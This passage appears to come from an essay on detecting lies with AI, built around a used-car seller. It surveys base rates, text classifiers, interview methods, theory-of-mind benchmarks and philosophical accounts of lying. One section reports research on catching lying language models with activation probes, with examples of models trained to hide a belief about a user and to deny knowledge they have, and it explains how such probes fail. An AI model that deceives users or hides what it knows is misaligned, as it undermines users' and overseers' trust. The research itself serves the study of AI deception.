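Someone who believed every seller would be right about 900 of the 1,000 statements, while the detector would be right about only 740. The detector still has some use, because believing everyone catches no lies, but its verdict is only a reason to look further, not to accuse anyone. A wrong accusation also does social harm, which depends on more than how often it happens. To make 90% of its accusations correct while still catching 74 of the 100 lies, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest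 statements.

The right base rate depends on the speaker and the subject. Levine notes on his website that most people lie infrequently and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. When a buyer asks about accidents, sellers who have had the car's frame straightened probably lie more often than people generally do. If half of them lie, three out of four of the detector's accusations would be right. But the assistant can place a seller in this group only if it has information about the repair, and with that information there is little need to analyze his wording.

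### Whether the limit is in the words or the methods

Loconte and colleagues suspect that no one can detect lies from words with more than 70% to 75% accuracy. Their main evidence is that very different methods reach similar accuracy. Experts who score statements by hand, using checklists of features that are supposed to distinguish real memories from invented ones, reach about 70%. If poor computing were the problem, one would expect better computers to have outperformed the checklists, but they haven't.

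The methods may be to blame. The labels are unreliable, the data cover few kinds of lie, and researchers have seldom trained an LLM on many datasets at once. Loconte and colleagues propose building a large shared collection of data in many languages and training a model on all of it, so that it might learn cues that hold across topics. Such a model could well be more dependable than today's, but it is less clear that it would be more accurate, because verifiable labels and independent tests tend to lower scores.

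A program that receives only the words "No, never" must give the same verdict on the lying seller and on one who is honestly mistaken, however good the program is. Longer statements leave more room for differences, but a careful liar can keep his answer short or describe a different car that really was accident-free. A better detector therefore needs information beyond the statement.

### Checking facts and asking better questions

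In *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical…*, Levine writes that most lies outside the laboratory are discovered afterwards, through evidence other than the liar's behaviour. He argues that people are much better at detecting lies when they can check facts, use what they already know, consider motives and encourage the speaker to be honest. Markowitz and Levine acknowledge that their experiment ruled out evidence and confessions, which they consider the two best ways to detect deception. The LLMs therefore scored 54.6% under conditions in which people also do poorly.

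An AI assistant might have an advantage here because it can read every document in the seller's files in seconds and compare the dates. But a false answer may be an honest mistake. The garage's invoice shows that the car crashed, and if it also has the seller's name on it and a record of his payment, it is strong evidence that he knew about the crash. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* notes that some lies concern matters nobody can check, such as a politician's opinions.

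Good questions can provide further evidence. Interviewers using the cognitive approach make lying harder, for example by asking for a story in reverse order. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put accuracy at 71% with this approach and 56% with standard interviewing. Another method looks for details that someone could verify, since liars tend to avoid them. Its accuracy is about 60% when it relies on the wording alone. An assistant could improve on this by checking the details. If the seller says a particular garage has always looked after the car, the assistant can ask for the service record.

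The order of the questions also matters. If the assistant has found the invoice and shows it to the seller at once, he can invent an explanation that fits. If the assistant first asks what repairs the car has had, an honest seller who misunderstood the buyer's question can mention the frame, while a liar has to leave it out or invent something that the invoice contradicts. The assistant can then ask the seller to explain any difference between his account and the invoice. His answer may still leave some doubt, but the assistant will learn far more from it than from his choice of words in "No, never."

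None of this helps much when there are no records and the liar has prepared, and the large studies of LLMs have not tested any of it. Researchers could give an assistant a file of genuine and irrelevant documents, let it question sellers, only some of whom had been told about a crash, and count how often it identified the liars and how often it accused honest sellers. This would be closer to the assistant's job than judging a paragraph from a stranger.

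### When the liar is a language model

The assistant itself may tell the seller something it has reason to believe is false. How often models do this is a separate question from whether anyone could detect it. Detecting a lie is in one respect easier with an LLM than with a person, because researchers can record what happens inside the model while it answers.

As an LLM processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses activations instead of features of the text. To train one, researchers get the model to produce honest and dishonest answers, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a weight for each number, often by the same logistic regression that a text classifier uses. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for honest answers from the average for dishonest ones.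 This gives a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a new answer's activations lie along it, the more suspicious the answer. In principle, a probe could distinguish an honest "I don't know" from a dishonest one, which no text classifier can do from the words alone.

Early results were encouraging. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six fairly small LLMs to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Probes did no better than chance on the smallest models but were over 90% accurate on a larger one trained to reason. The researchers doubted that this was real deception, since the models were only writing arguments as instructed.

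Later tests were harder. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, of the UK's AI Security Institute, re-examined a well-known probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging only 1% of honest ones. They found an error in how its code set the threshold for an alarm, and the corrected figure was 73.2%. They then tested two probes and a detector based on the probabilities of a model's words, along with an LLM that read the models' written reasoning. When the models lied because a prompt had told them to, the three detectors that did not read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and truths that a detector gets right, so 0.5 is chance.)

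The same three detectors scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on models that the researchers had trained to lie. One of these models held a hidden belief that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form, *je suis allée*, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked whether it knew the user's gender, it answered that it had no information. Its written reasoning contained both the belief and the decision to deny it. The LLM that read this reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. A model that did not write out its plan would be much harder to catch this way.

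Researchers have trouble establishing when an LLM is lying, as they do with people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways an apparent lie may be something else. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a swindler may be acting a part, and some prompts seem to change what a model takes to be true. A probe trained on such examples could detect reflexes or role-play well and still miss a strategic lie.

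Even if the labels are correct, a probe may learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this by having models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored each probe on how reliably it ranked true answers above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. But a probe could score that well just by detecting the instruction to play a character. When both kinds of answer followed the same instruction, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually rated the false answer as more truthful.

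Another of their tests asks a model for 7 + 6 and tells it to put the answer in square brackets. The answer "[11]" is false but obeys the instruction, while "(13)" is true but disobeys it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the false answer as more truthful, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, because models are usually trained to be honest and a dishonest answer is normally also a disobedient one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar confusion between lying and negation. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer falsely, so that obeying did not always mean telling the truth. It scored 0.98 on the characters and got the brackets test entirely right. They designed it to avoid these particular mistakes, so it may still make others.

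*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that sometimes denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, even though they had shown they could answer it. Nearly all the lies in the data were denials, so a detector could do well by flagging every "I do not know". The researchers therefore compared lies and honest answers that used exactly the same sentence. On two of the four models, their main probes based on role-played deceivers did no better than random directions.

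They then built a probe for knowledge. They placed the same denial after 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded private details, and took the difference in activations between the two sets. This probe separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. So the activations can contain evidence that the words lack, though not reliably enough to act on. When the researchers set six detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

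This is a serious limitation when lies are rare. If 1 in 1,000 of an assistant's answers were a lie, a detector with that best figure would catch 470 of the 1,000 lies in a million answers and also flag 9,990 honest ones. Fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. An investigator could still use the alarms to choose which answers to examine, but would need other evidence before calling any of them a lie.

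## Whether a machine can grasp why people lie and what others expect

The garage's invoice can show that the seller's answer was false, and a record of his payment can suggest that he knew. The assistant still has to work out why he gave that answer. He may have forgotten the crash and need a reminder, but if he is hiding it, the assistant needs an argument, and which one might work depends on what he hopes to gain.

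### A motive that outranks honesty

In *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (2014), the philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell describe what a machine would need to keep track of to tell such cases apart. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say only what they believe to be true. They treat following this rule as a goal and have the machine assume that everybody has it. But a speaker can have another goal that he ranks above this one. Isaac and Bridewell call that higher-ranked goal an ulterior motive, and they think it is what makes speech deceptive.

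An ulterior motive in this sense need not be secret or lead to a falsehood. In one of Isaac and Bridewell's examples, a patient asks an emergency doctor for Vicodin, an addictive painkiller, to treat a severe headache. He may have a real headache and also want to sell the drug. Isaac and Bridewell can therefore avoid the dispute over whether every liar intends to deceive. The car seller wants the buyer to believe something false only because he wants to sell her the car, so anyone who hopes to change his mind has to address that wish.

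Let P stand for "the car has been in an accident". The assistant has read the invoice and believes P, and the seller denies it. In Isaac and Bridewell's notation, B means that someone believes something, G means that someone has it as a goal, and ig(P) stands for not knowing whether P is true. To conclude that the seller is lying in order to sell the car, the assistant would attribute four things to him:

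- (B seller P): he believes that the car crashed.
- (B seller (B buyer ig(P))): he believes that the buyer does not know whether it did.
- (G seller (B buyer not(P))): he wants her to believe that it did not.
- (G seller defeat(sell the car, T)): he ranks selling the car above honesty.

Each of these is something the assistant believes, so the full form of the first is (B assistant (B seller P)). The assistant could be wrong about any of them, and changing one can change how the seller's denial should be classified. The table applies Isaac and Bridewell's categories to that denial.

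| What the assistant thinks the seller believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The car crashed | Lie | Slip of the tongue |
| He does not know whether it crashed | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| The car never crashed | Paltering | Honest mistake |

"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without caring whether what one says is true. A seller who bought the car last month and says whatever will sell it is bullshitting. Paltering is the odd entry in Isaac and Bridewell's scheme, because it covers a seller who sincerely tells the buyer that the car never crashed but would have said so even if he believed it had. The scheme counts him as deceptive because he has an ulterior motive. Most people would probably say that he was lucky not to have to lie.

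### The same words as a mistake, a white lie and a fraud

A seller who is asked whether his car has ever been in a crash may answer "No, never", and that answer can be false for different reasons. If a previous owner hid the crash from him, he has made an honest mistake, and the assistant only has to show him the invoice. If he knows about the crash but wants to spare his grandmother, who isn't buying the car and worries whenever he drives, he is telling a white lie. If he knows and says it to the buyer to get a better price, he is committing fraud.

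The seller's belief about the car is the same in the last two cases, and in both he wants his listener to believe something false. The cases differ in what he ranked above honesty. Bridewell and Isaac, in *Reasoning About Deceit*, explain that honesty is one of several standing norms of conversation, along with politeness, brevity and relevance, and that these norms sometimes conflict. In their example, Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair tells him he is the best. Alistair has put politeness above honesty, but politeness is also a norm. They reserve "deception proper" for cases in which some other goal outranks the norms, as when a used-car salesman puts selling the car above telling the truth. The grandmother has still been told a lie on the traditional definition, and this account doesn't settle whether that lie was wrong.

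Nobody can observe a motive directly, so the assistant would have to infer the one that best explains the seller's behaviour. Suppose Alistair praises Will's singing, but talent-show judges laugh at it. Will can conclude that Alistair either has no ear for music or was being kind. If Alistair otherwise shows good taste, kindness is the better explanation. Similarly, if the seller described the crash to his insurer last month but left it out of his advertisement, he probably has not forgotten it.

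Isaac and Bridewell offer a rough method for such inferences but no detailed rules, and their scheme has two weaknesses that matter in a car sale. First, to save effort, the machine assumes that other people believe whatever it believes, unless it has a reason to think otherwise. An assistant that has just read the invoice would therefore start by assuming that the buyer knows about the crash and that the seller remembers it, which is unfair to a seller who never knew. Second, the scheme covers only people who are aware of their own ignorance, such as a buyer who asks about accidents. It leaves out the buyer who has never thought about accidents, although she is the easiest person to deceive by saying nothing.

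### False beliefs, irony and white lies

An LLM has no separate, labelled records of what the buyer believes and what the seller wants, so researchers test its theory of mind much as psychologists test a child's, by telling it stories and asking about the characters.

The best-known test is the false-belief task. In one version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 new tasks, which a research assistant wrote by hand so that the models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Meanwhile, Tomer Ullman had changed such stories so that the character no longer had a false belief, for instance by making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often answered as if she still did.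 These results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but Ullman's method is still a good way to catch a model that has learned the familiar pattern of a story without understanding it.

*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two other tests that come closer to lying. In an irony test, the model must recognise that a speaker means something other than what he says, often the opposite. In a faux pas test, it must recognise that a character has said something hurtful without realising it. The same false sentence can be an ironic remark, a faux pas or a lie, so a machine that could not tell them apart would mistake jokes for lies.

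Recent models do well on short stories of this kind. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, based on 46 types of task. By late 2025 the best models, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, answered more than 80% correctly overall. Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal speech, which includes irony and white lies, were between 80% and 95%.

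The models were much worse at working out what other people can perceive. Their median score on those questions was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while human experts agreed on every answer. Some of these questions require imagining how objects look from another position, which an assistant handling a car sale seldom has to do. GPT-5.1's score of 62% on a task about whether someone knows something, given what that person has or has not seen, is more worrying. Whether the buyer has seen the invoice is a question of this kind. The model scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, even though children master that task later.

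White lies in longer conversations are also harder for models than the multiple-choice scores suggest. For *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 conversations in which people come and go, so that some know the truth, some hear only the lie, and some know the reason for it. The lies ranged from excuses for declining an invitation to telling a child that Santa is real. Models had to say whether a statement was true and why the speaker had made it. People were right more than 85% of the time on every type of question, although only 12 people took the test. None of the nine models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, got both answers right in even half the cases.

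Liu and colleagues found two reasons for this. First, the models relied on contradictions. DeepSeek-V3 recognised 79% of the false statements when the conversation included a plain statement of the truth, but only 35% when it had to infer the lie from the speaker's situation. Second, the models relied on the answer options. DeepSeek-V3 picked the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but when it had to explain the motive in its own words, its answers matched the right one only 26% to 36% of the time, depending on the scoring method. The car seller's assistant would have to identify his money worries as a motive without such a list.

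### Knowing what someone believes and using it

A model can also state correctly what a person believes and then fail to use that knowledge. The clearest evidence comes from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories, some of them about hidden flaws in second-hand goods. In one story, Mary picks up a tin of mouldy crisps in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked three questions about each story. In this case they asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, once the model was told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

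Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the stronger models.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
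| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A confused model would get about half the answers right, but GPT-4o scored 15% because it consistently labelled people unreasonable for not acting on facts they had no way of knowing. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, reasoning that the neighbour would want to be safe "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake. It assumed that the neighbour had the same information it did, much as Isaac and Bridewell's machine does by default. An assistant that makes this error might blame the buyer for trusting the seller, or condemn a seller who never knew about the crash.

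The models did better when Gu and colleagues reminded them, in the question, of their own answer about what the person knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judging whether behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o improved to 83% and 42%. Telling the models to think step by step helped less, because they could reason at length without considering what the person knew. At least some of the failures therefore happen because the model does not consider the person's beliefs unless reminded of them.

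In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested how far such help goes with three smaller models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised what people knew 99% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 29% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63%, and worked examples raised it to 66%, but with the examples its accuracy at judging reasonableness fell from 26% to 14%. On a different test, in which characters' beliefs and feelings change over time, the best model answered only 42% of the questions correctly, even when given tables of every character's state of mind. Beliefs also change during a sale, for instance when the buyer looks under the car. Saxena and colleagues think the models can do better than ordinary tests suggest, but they leave open whether the models lack some of the reasoning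 ability they need.

*DialToM* (2026) cites another benchmark with a similar gap, so the gap is probably not specific to Gu and colleagues' stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes predicting what others think or will do from adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction, and notes that LLMs do not reliably act in line with what they say about other people's minds.

Experiments with games suggest the opposite. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had LLMs and 251 people play repeatedly against computer programs. In one game, an employee decides each day whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. The program played the employer and anticipated how the employee would react to its choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The other game was rock-paper-scissors with the moves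 renamed as meaningless letters, and the opponents varied in how deeply they reasoned about the player's next move. GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent's depth of reasoning and outperformed people.

This is good evidence that a model can act on an estimate of what someone else will do, but weaker evidence that it understands that person's mind. Sohail and colleagues also had some older models predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. All of them earned more in the employment game, even though Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted worse than chance and DeepSeek no better than chance. Accurate predictions alone therefore cannot explain the extra earnings. In a game, it is also obvious that the opponent's next move matters, whereas in the story about the crisps the model has to realise for itself that Mary's ignorance matters. The assistant in the car sale also has to work out for itself what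 matters.

Laboratories have released stronger models since these experiments, so the gap may have narrowed. Even so, the assistant could take a precaution suggested by the reminder results and list what the seller and the buyer each knew at the time before it judges the seller. It could then check its verdict against that list.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

The assistant also needs to know what the buyer is entitled to expect. LLMs are very good at the related task of predicting how appropriate people will find ordinary behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. A group of 555 Americans had each rated 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9, and GPT-4.5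 had to predict the average rating of each scenario.

The model's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Later models did nearly as well by this measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

The comparison is somewhat generous to the models because they predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own. Someone who disagrees with most people about chewing gum on a bus may still know what most people think. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are largely reporting what they take the shared norm to be. The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted that people would disapprove of waving to a friend in one's own room, giving it 3.0 when people gave it 7.7. Different models tended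 to make mistakes about the same scenarios, so checking one model's answer against another's would not reliably catch them.

All the participants were American, and the models do much worse when norms vary between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey ratings at only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as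 talking or reading a newspaper.

Asking in the local language helped a little. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own picture of the United States, and the fourth model's answers were nearly as close to it. An assistant advising a seller outside the United States might therefore apply American ideas of what is polite or honest without being asked to.

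Models also have more trouble when they have to interpret a scene. Strimling and colleagues list *EgoNormia*, a 2025 test by Rezaei and colleagues that uses video filmed from a participant's point of view, among several resources that have produced mixed results. In these tests, models handle structured scenarios well but struggle when the right answer depends on subtle features of the context. The phrase "reading in church" tells a model which behaviour and setting matter, but a model shown a scene has to identify them itself. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that it may misjudge what the people in the scene can see. In a car sale conducted by text, the hard part is noticing that a buyer has stopped haggling and is now asking a serious question.

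### Predicting disapproval and responding to it

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that nine in ten people would condemn the seller's answer. A confidence trickster could make the same prediction, since he needs to know what outrages people so that he can hide it from them. An assistant that understands public opinion very well might likewise advise the seller to hide the invoice because buyers get so angry about hidden crashes.

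To respond to the buyer's expectation, the assistant would have to treat it as a reason to give her a true answer, and not only as a sign that lying could cause trouble. The prediction studies do not test for this. Strimling and colleagues say they measured how well a model picks up shared opinions from its training text, not whether it understands norms as a person does. Their 37 behaviours include fighting and flirting but not lying, and the ratings show what people think is appropriate without showing what they would feel wronged by. The buyer thinks the seller owes her the truth, whereas someone who disapproves of a stranger mumbling at the cinema does not usually think the stranger owes her anything.

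In Isaac and Bridewell's account, honesty is one of the goals that the machine attributes to people, and what matters about a person is how highly he ranks it. A machine could represent the seller's ranking perfectly and still rank its own goals badly. Finding out how the assistant ranks honesty requires watching what it does when the seller asks it to help with the lie.

Prediction is still useful because an assistant that cannot tell what buyers expect cannot distinguish a lie from ordinary haggling, even with good intentions. If the seller protests that buyers don't mind about old crashes, he is making a claim about other people's opinions, which an assistant that predicts them well is well placed to correct.

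### What to do about a suspected lie

How much the assistant needs to find out depends on what it is about to do. In Isaac and Bridewell's example of the patient who wants Vicodin, an emergency doctor may need to know only whether he is lying, because a patient who is lying should be turned away. A family doctor may need to know why, because a patient who plans to sell the pills can be sent home, while one who is addicted needs treatment. Bridewell and Isaac's *Recognizing Deception* likewise describes a system that could adapt its response after detecting a lie.

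If the seller asks the assistant to tell the buyer in writing that the car has never crashed, the assistant should not send the statement, because it is false whether he is lying or mistaken. To talk him out of a lie, however, the assistant needs to know his motive. It could sensibly begin with a question that suits both possibilities, such as "There's a bill here for straightening the frame. Is it for this car?" A seller who has made a mistake can then correct himself without embarrassment. Bridewell and Isaac think that clarification or evidence should resolve a disagreement if there is no ulterior motive, so if the seller looks at the bill and still insists that the car has never crashed, the assistant has more reason to suspect him.

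Accusing him outright would be riskier, and a machine's verdict may also change how other people behave. People are usually reluctant to accuse one another of lying, partly because false accusations do social harm. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk and colleagues trained a text classifier that detected lies more accurately than people do. They then ran an experiment in which participants decided, with money at stake, whether to accuse someone. Participants who had no access to the classifier seldom made accusations. Among those who could ask for its verdict, only a minority did, but they relied on it consistently. They were more willing to follow a verdict of "lie" than participants who received one without asking, although they were not more inclined to accuse people in general.

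One explanation is that a machine's verdict lets people escape some of the blame for a false accusation. Another is that only people who already trust machines ask for a verdict. Either way, the result is worrying if lies are rare, because most of an imperfect detector's accusations will then be false, and the people who consult it are the most likely to repeat them. An assistant working for the buyer would do less harm by suggesting that she ask for the service record than by telling her that the seller was probably lying.

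The seller's assistant could also use deception itself, for example by saying that it has no access to his files and waiting for him to contradict the invoice. A study of public attitudes suggests that people would object. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), a summary from the study's publisher, Frontiers, reports that people found it acceptable for a robot to lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not to lie about its own capabilities. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* adds that nearly 500 people took part and that they disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed. People apparently accept from a robot the sort of white lie the seller told his grandmother, but expect it to be open about what it is and can do.

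The study cannot show exactly which feature of the lies people objected to. The kind lie was told in a medical setting, the secret filming happened during cleaning, and the remaining deception took place in a shop, so participants may have been reacting partly to the setting or to the invasion of privacy. They were also judging imaginary robots, and might be less forgiving of a machine that had lied to them. Even so, the study gives an assistant good reason not to deny having the invoice, although it can ask about repairs before mentioning the invoice. Participants usually blamed developers or other third parties for a robot's deception, so the company that supplied the assistant could expect to be blamed too.

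## The reasons against lying and how a machine could give them

Once the assistant knows that the seller is lying, and has some idea why, it has to explain to him why lying is wrong. Philosophers disagree about the reason, and their disagreement matters in practice. If lying is wrong only because it does harm, for example, the seller can answer that the repair was a good one and the buyer will be fine.

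Three lies are useful for testing the explanations. Almost everyone condemns the seller's "No, never" when he says it to the buyer. Many people would excuse him for saying it to his worried grandmother. Nearly everyone thinks you should lie to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house.

### Making an exception of oneself

Immanuel Kant's arguments start from the rule a person acts on, which he calls a maxim. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he says people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow. He imagines a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he never can. If everyone in need made such promises, lenders would laugh at them, and nobody could borrow money that way.

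Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, reads this as a practical test, which an action fails if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everybody used it for that purpose. The seller's lie fails the test because if every seller with a damaged car denied the damage, buyers would ignore the denials and his denial would not raise the price. He needs other sellers to be honest while he makes an exception of himself.

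Kant also says that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. The borrower treats the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing. Korsgaard points out that this is different from saying that the lender would mind. A lender who sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway has made a gift, perhaps while pretending to accept the promise, but has not accepted a false promise. To agree to something, a person has to know what is going on and have some power to stop it, and someone deceived by a lie lacks that knowledge.

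The buyer agrees to buy a car that has never crashed. She might have bought the damaged one for the same price, but the seller never let her make that choice. Korsgaard compares this to operating a person's reason like a machine, by finding which lever produces the desired result.

By this standard, the lie to the grandmother is wrong too, since she cannot agree to a comforting falsehood while she believes it. Korsgaard thinks the same ideal counts against tidying up an anecdote to be sure of a laugh. That seems too strict a rule for everyday life, but it explains why people can feel belittled when they discover that their family has been lying to protect them. The universal-law test leaves more room for politeness. Korsgaard says a false story told as a joke is harmless because amusement does not depend on deception. Likewise, a guest who calls a dull meal delicious may deceive nobody if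 every guest says it.

### The murderer's question

Kant is notorious for arguing that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is in your house. The French writer Benjamin Constant had argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant rejects this in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), where he says you must answer truthfully if you cannot avoid answering yes or no. He thinks a lie would not wrong the murderer, but would wrong humanity in general by making people's statements, and the contracts that rest on them, less credible. He adds that a liar is responsible for whatever follows, which could include the friend's death if he has slipped out of the house and the lie sends the murderer to him.

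Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, calls Kant's argument about contracts "woefully inadequate" and says that Kant took it from the theologian Johann David Michaelis. The criticism seems right, because one lie to a murderer will not stop people from trusting contracts, and a truthful answer is far more likely than a lie to get the friend killed.

Korsgaard argues that Kant's own principles allow the lie. Her murderer hides his purpose and assumes that you don't know who he is. He would therefore believe you even if everyone lied to murderers, which means the lie passes the universal-law test. It still fails the test of treating people as ends, but she thinks that test describes how people would behave in an ideal world. She concludes that morality needs special principles for dealing with evil. Under these principles, people may resist lies with lies,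 as they may resist force with force, and you owe it to yourself not to let a murderer use your honesty as a tool.

*Korsgaard's "Inquiring Murderer" problem* (2010) objects that the first step works only if the murderer doesn't realise that you know what he is. Timmermann notes that the murderer in older versions of the story arrives openly with a sword, and asks why we should be free to lie to a deceitful murderer but not to an honest one. Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, also rejects the first step, arguing that the universal-law test does commit Kant to his strict conclusion. Korsgaard's appeal to special principles survives these objections better, because an open murderer is also trying to make you his tool, but it requires admitting that Kant's ideal cannot guide us in every situation.

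The car seller might also call his lie self-defence if the buyer has bluffed about another offer. Korsgaard discusses a similar case, in which a philanthropist poses as a survey-taker to find people who deserve his money. Her argument does not show that lying to him is forbidden, but she thinks it is better to tell him that you know what he is doing. The seller can likewise tell the buyer that he knows about the bluff, so the bluff gives him no reason to hide the car's weak frame.

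### Harm and lost trust

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Suppose the lie adds £1,000 to the price. The seller gains what the buyer loses, so the money alone doesn't make the world worse unless the buyer needs it more. The danger matters more, since she will drive a car with a weak frame and have no reason to get it checked. The lie may also damage trust. Buyers who discover such lies become suspicious of all sellers, and honest owners then get less for sound cars.

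John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), thought that every departure from the truth slightly weakens people's trust in one another's word, and that society depends on that trust. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal. Samuel Johnson, whom Timmermann quotes in the *Introduction* (2025) to his book on Kant's essay, also thought that people must accept some inconvenience to preserve that trust. But he said you may lie to a murderer because you already have an obligation not to betray his intended victim.

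On this view, the lie to the grandmother may be harmless or even kind. The main risk is that she finds out, because then she will not believe him the next time he says he is fine.

Timmermann also reports that Kant objected to arguing from harm because showing that lies hurt people establishes a duty to be kind, not a duty to be truthful. The objection has merit, because if the seller had silently hidden the invoice and the same collision had followed, a consequentialist would have to call his silence as bad as the lie. The argument from harm can therefore satisfy people who doubt that lying is especially wrong, but others need a different explanation.

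A lie that nobody discovers is a harder case. Suppose the frame holds, and the buyer scraps the car ten years later without learning of the crash. The lie has cost her some money but hasn't reduced public trust. A consequentialist can reply that the seller couldn't know it would turn out so well, and that people who stand to gain from a lie are bad at estimating its risks. That is a good reason to follow a rule against lying, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with this lie apart from the risk.

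### Bok's test of public justification

In *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok takes a position between Kant's and the consequentialists'. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* summarises her Principle of Veracity as a very strong moral presumption against lying. Under this principle, lying requires an excuse that telling the truth normally does not. Bok asks would-be liars to look for an honest alternative first. If they find none, they should set out the moral reasons for and against the lie, and then ask what a public of reasonable people would say about those reasons. That public must include people who see the lie from the perspective of the deceived.

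The seller's lie fails at once, because he can disclose the crash, attach the invoice and lower the price. If he says he needs the extra money, reasonable people who also buy cars will not accept that excuse. He may also be able to tell his grandmother the truth, since she might take the news of a minor crash better than he expects. Bok distrusts white lies partly because each one looks too trivial to think about. The lie to the murderer passes easily, since there is no safe honest answer and hardly anyone would object.

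The result depends on who judges. A group of dishonest dealers might approve of the seller's lie, so Bok's insistence on the victim's point of view is essential. Reasonable people will also disagree about some white lies. Still, the test suits an assistant well because the seller can carry it out himself, without accepting any moral theory, by imagining that he has to defend his answer with the buyer in the room.

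### Abusing the trust that an assertion invites

Carson's idea that a liar guarantees the truth of what he says suggests another explanation of why lying is wrong. When the seller says "No, never," he invites the buyer to rely on his word instead of checking, and betrays her trust with the same words. In the 1770s, according to Timmermann, Kant held the related view that a lie breaks a tacit social contract that allows people to exchange information, but he accepted untruths in some extreme cases.

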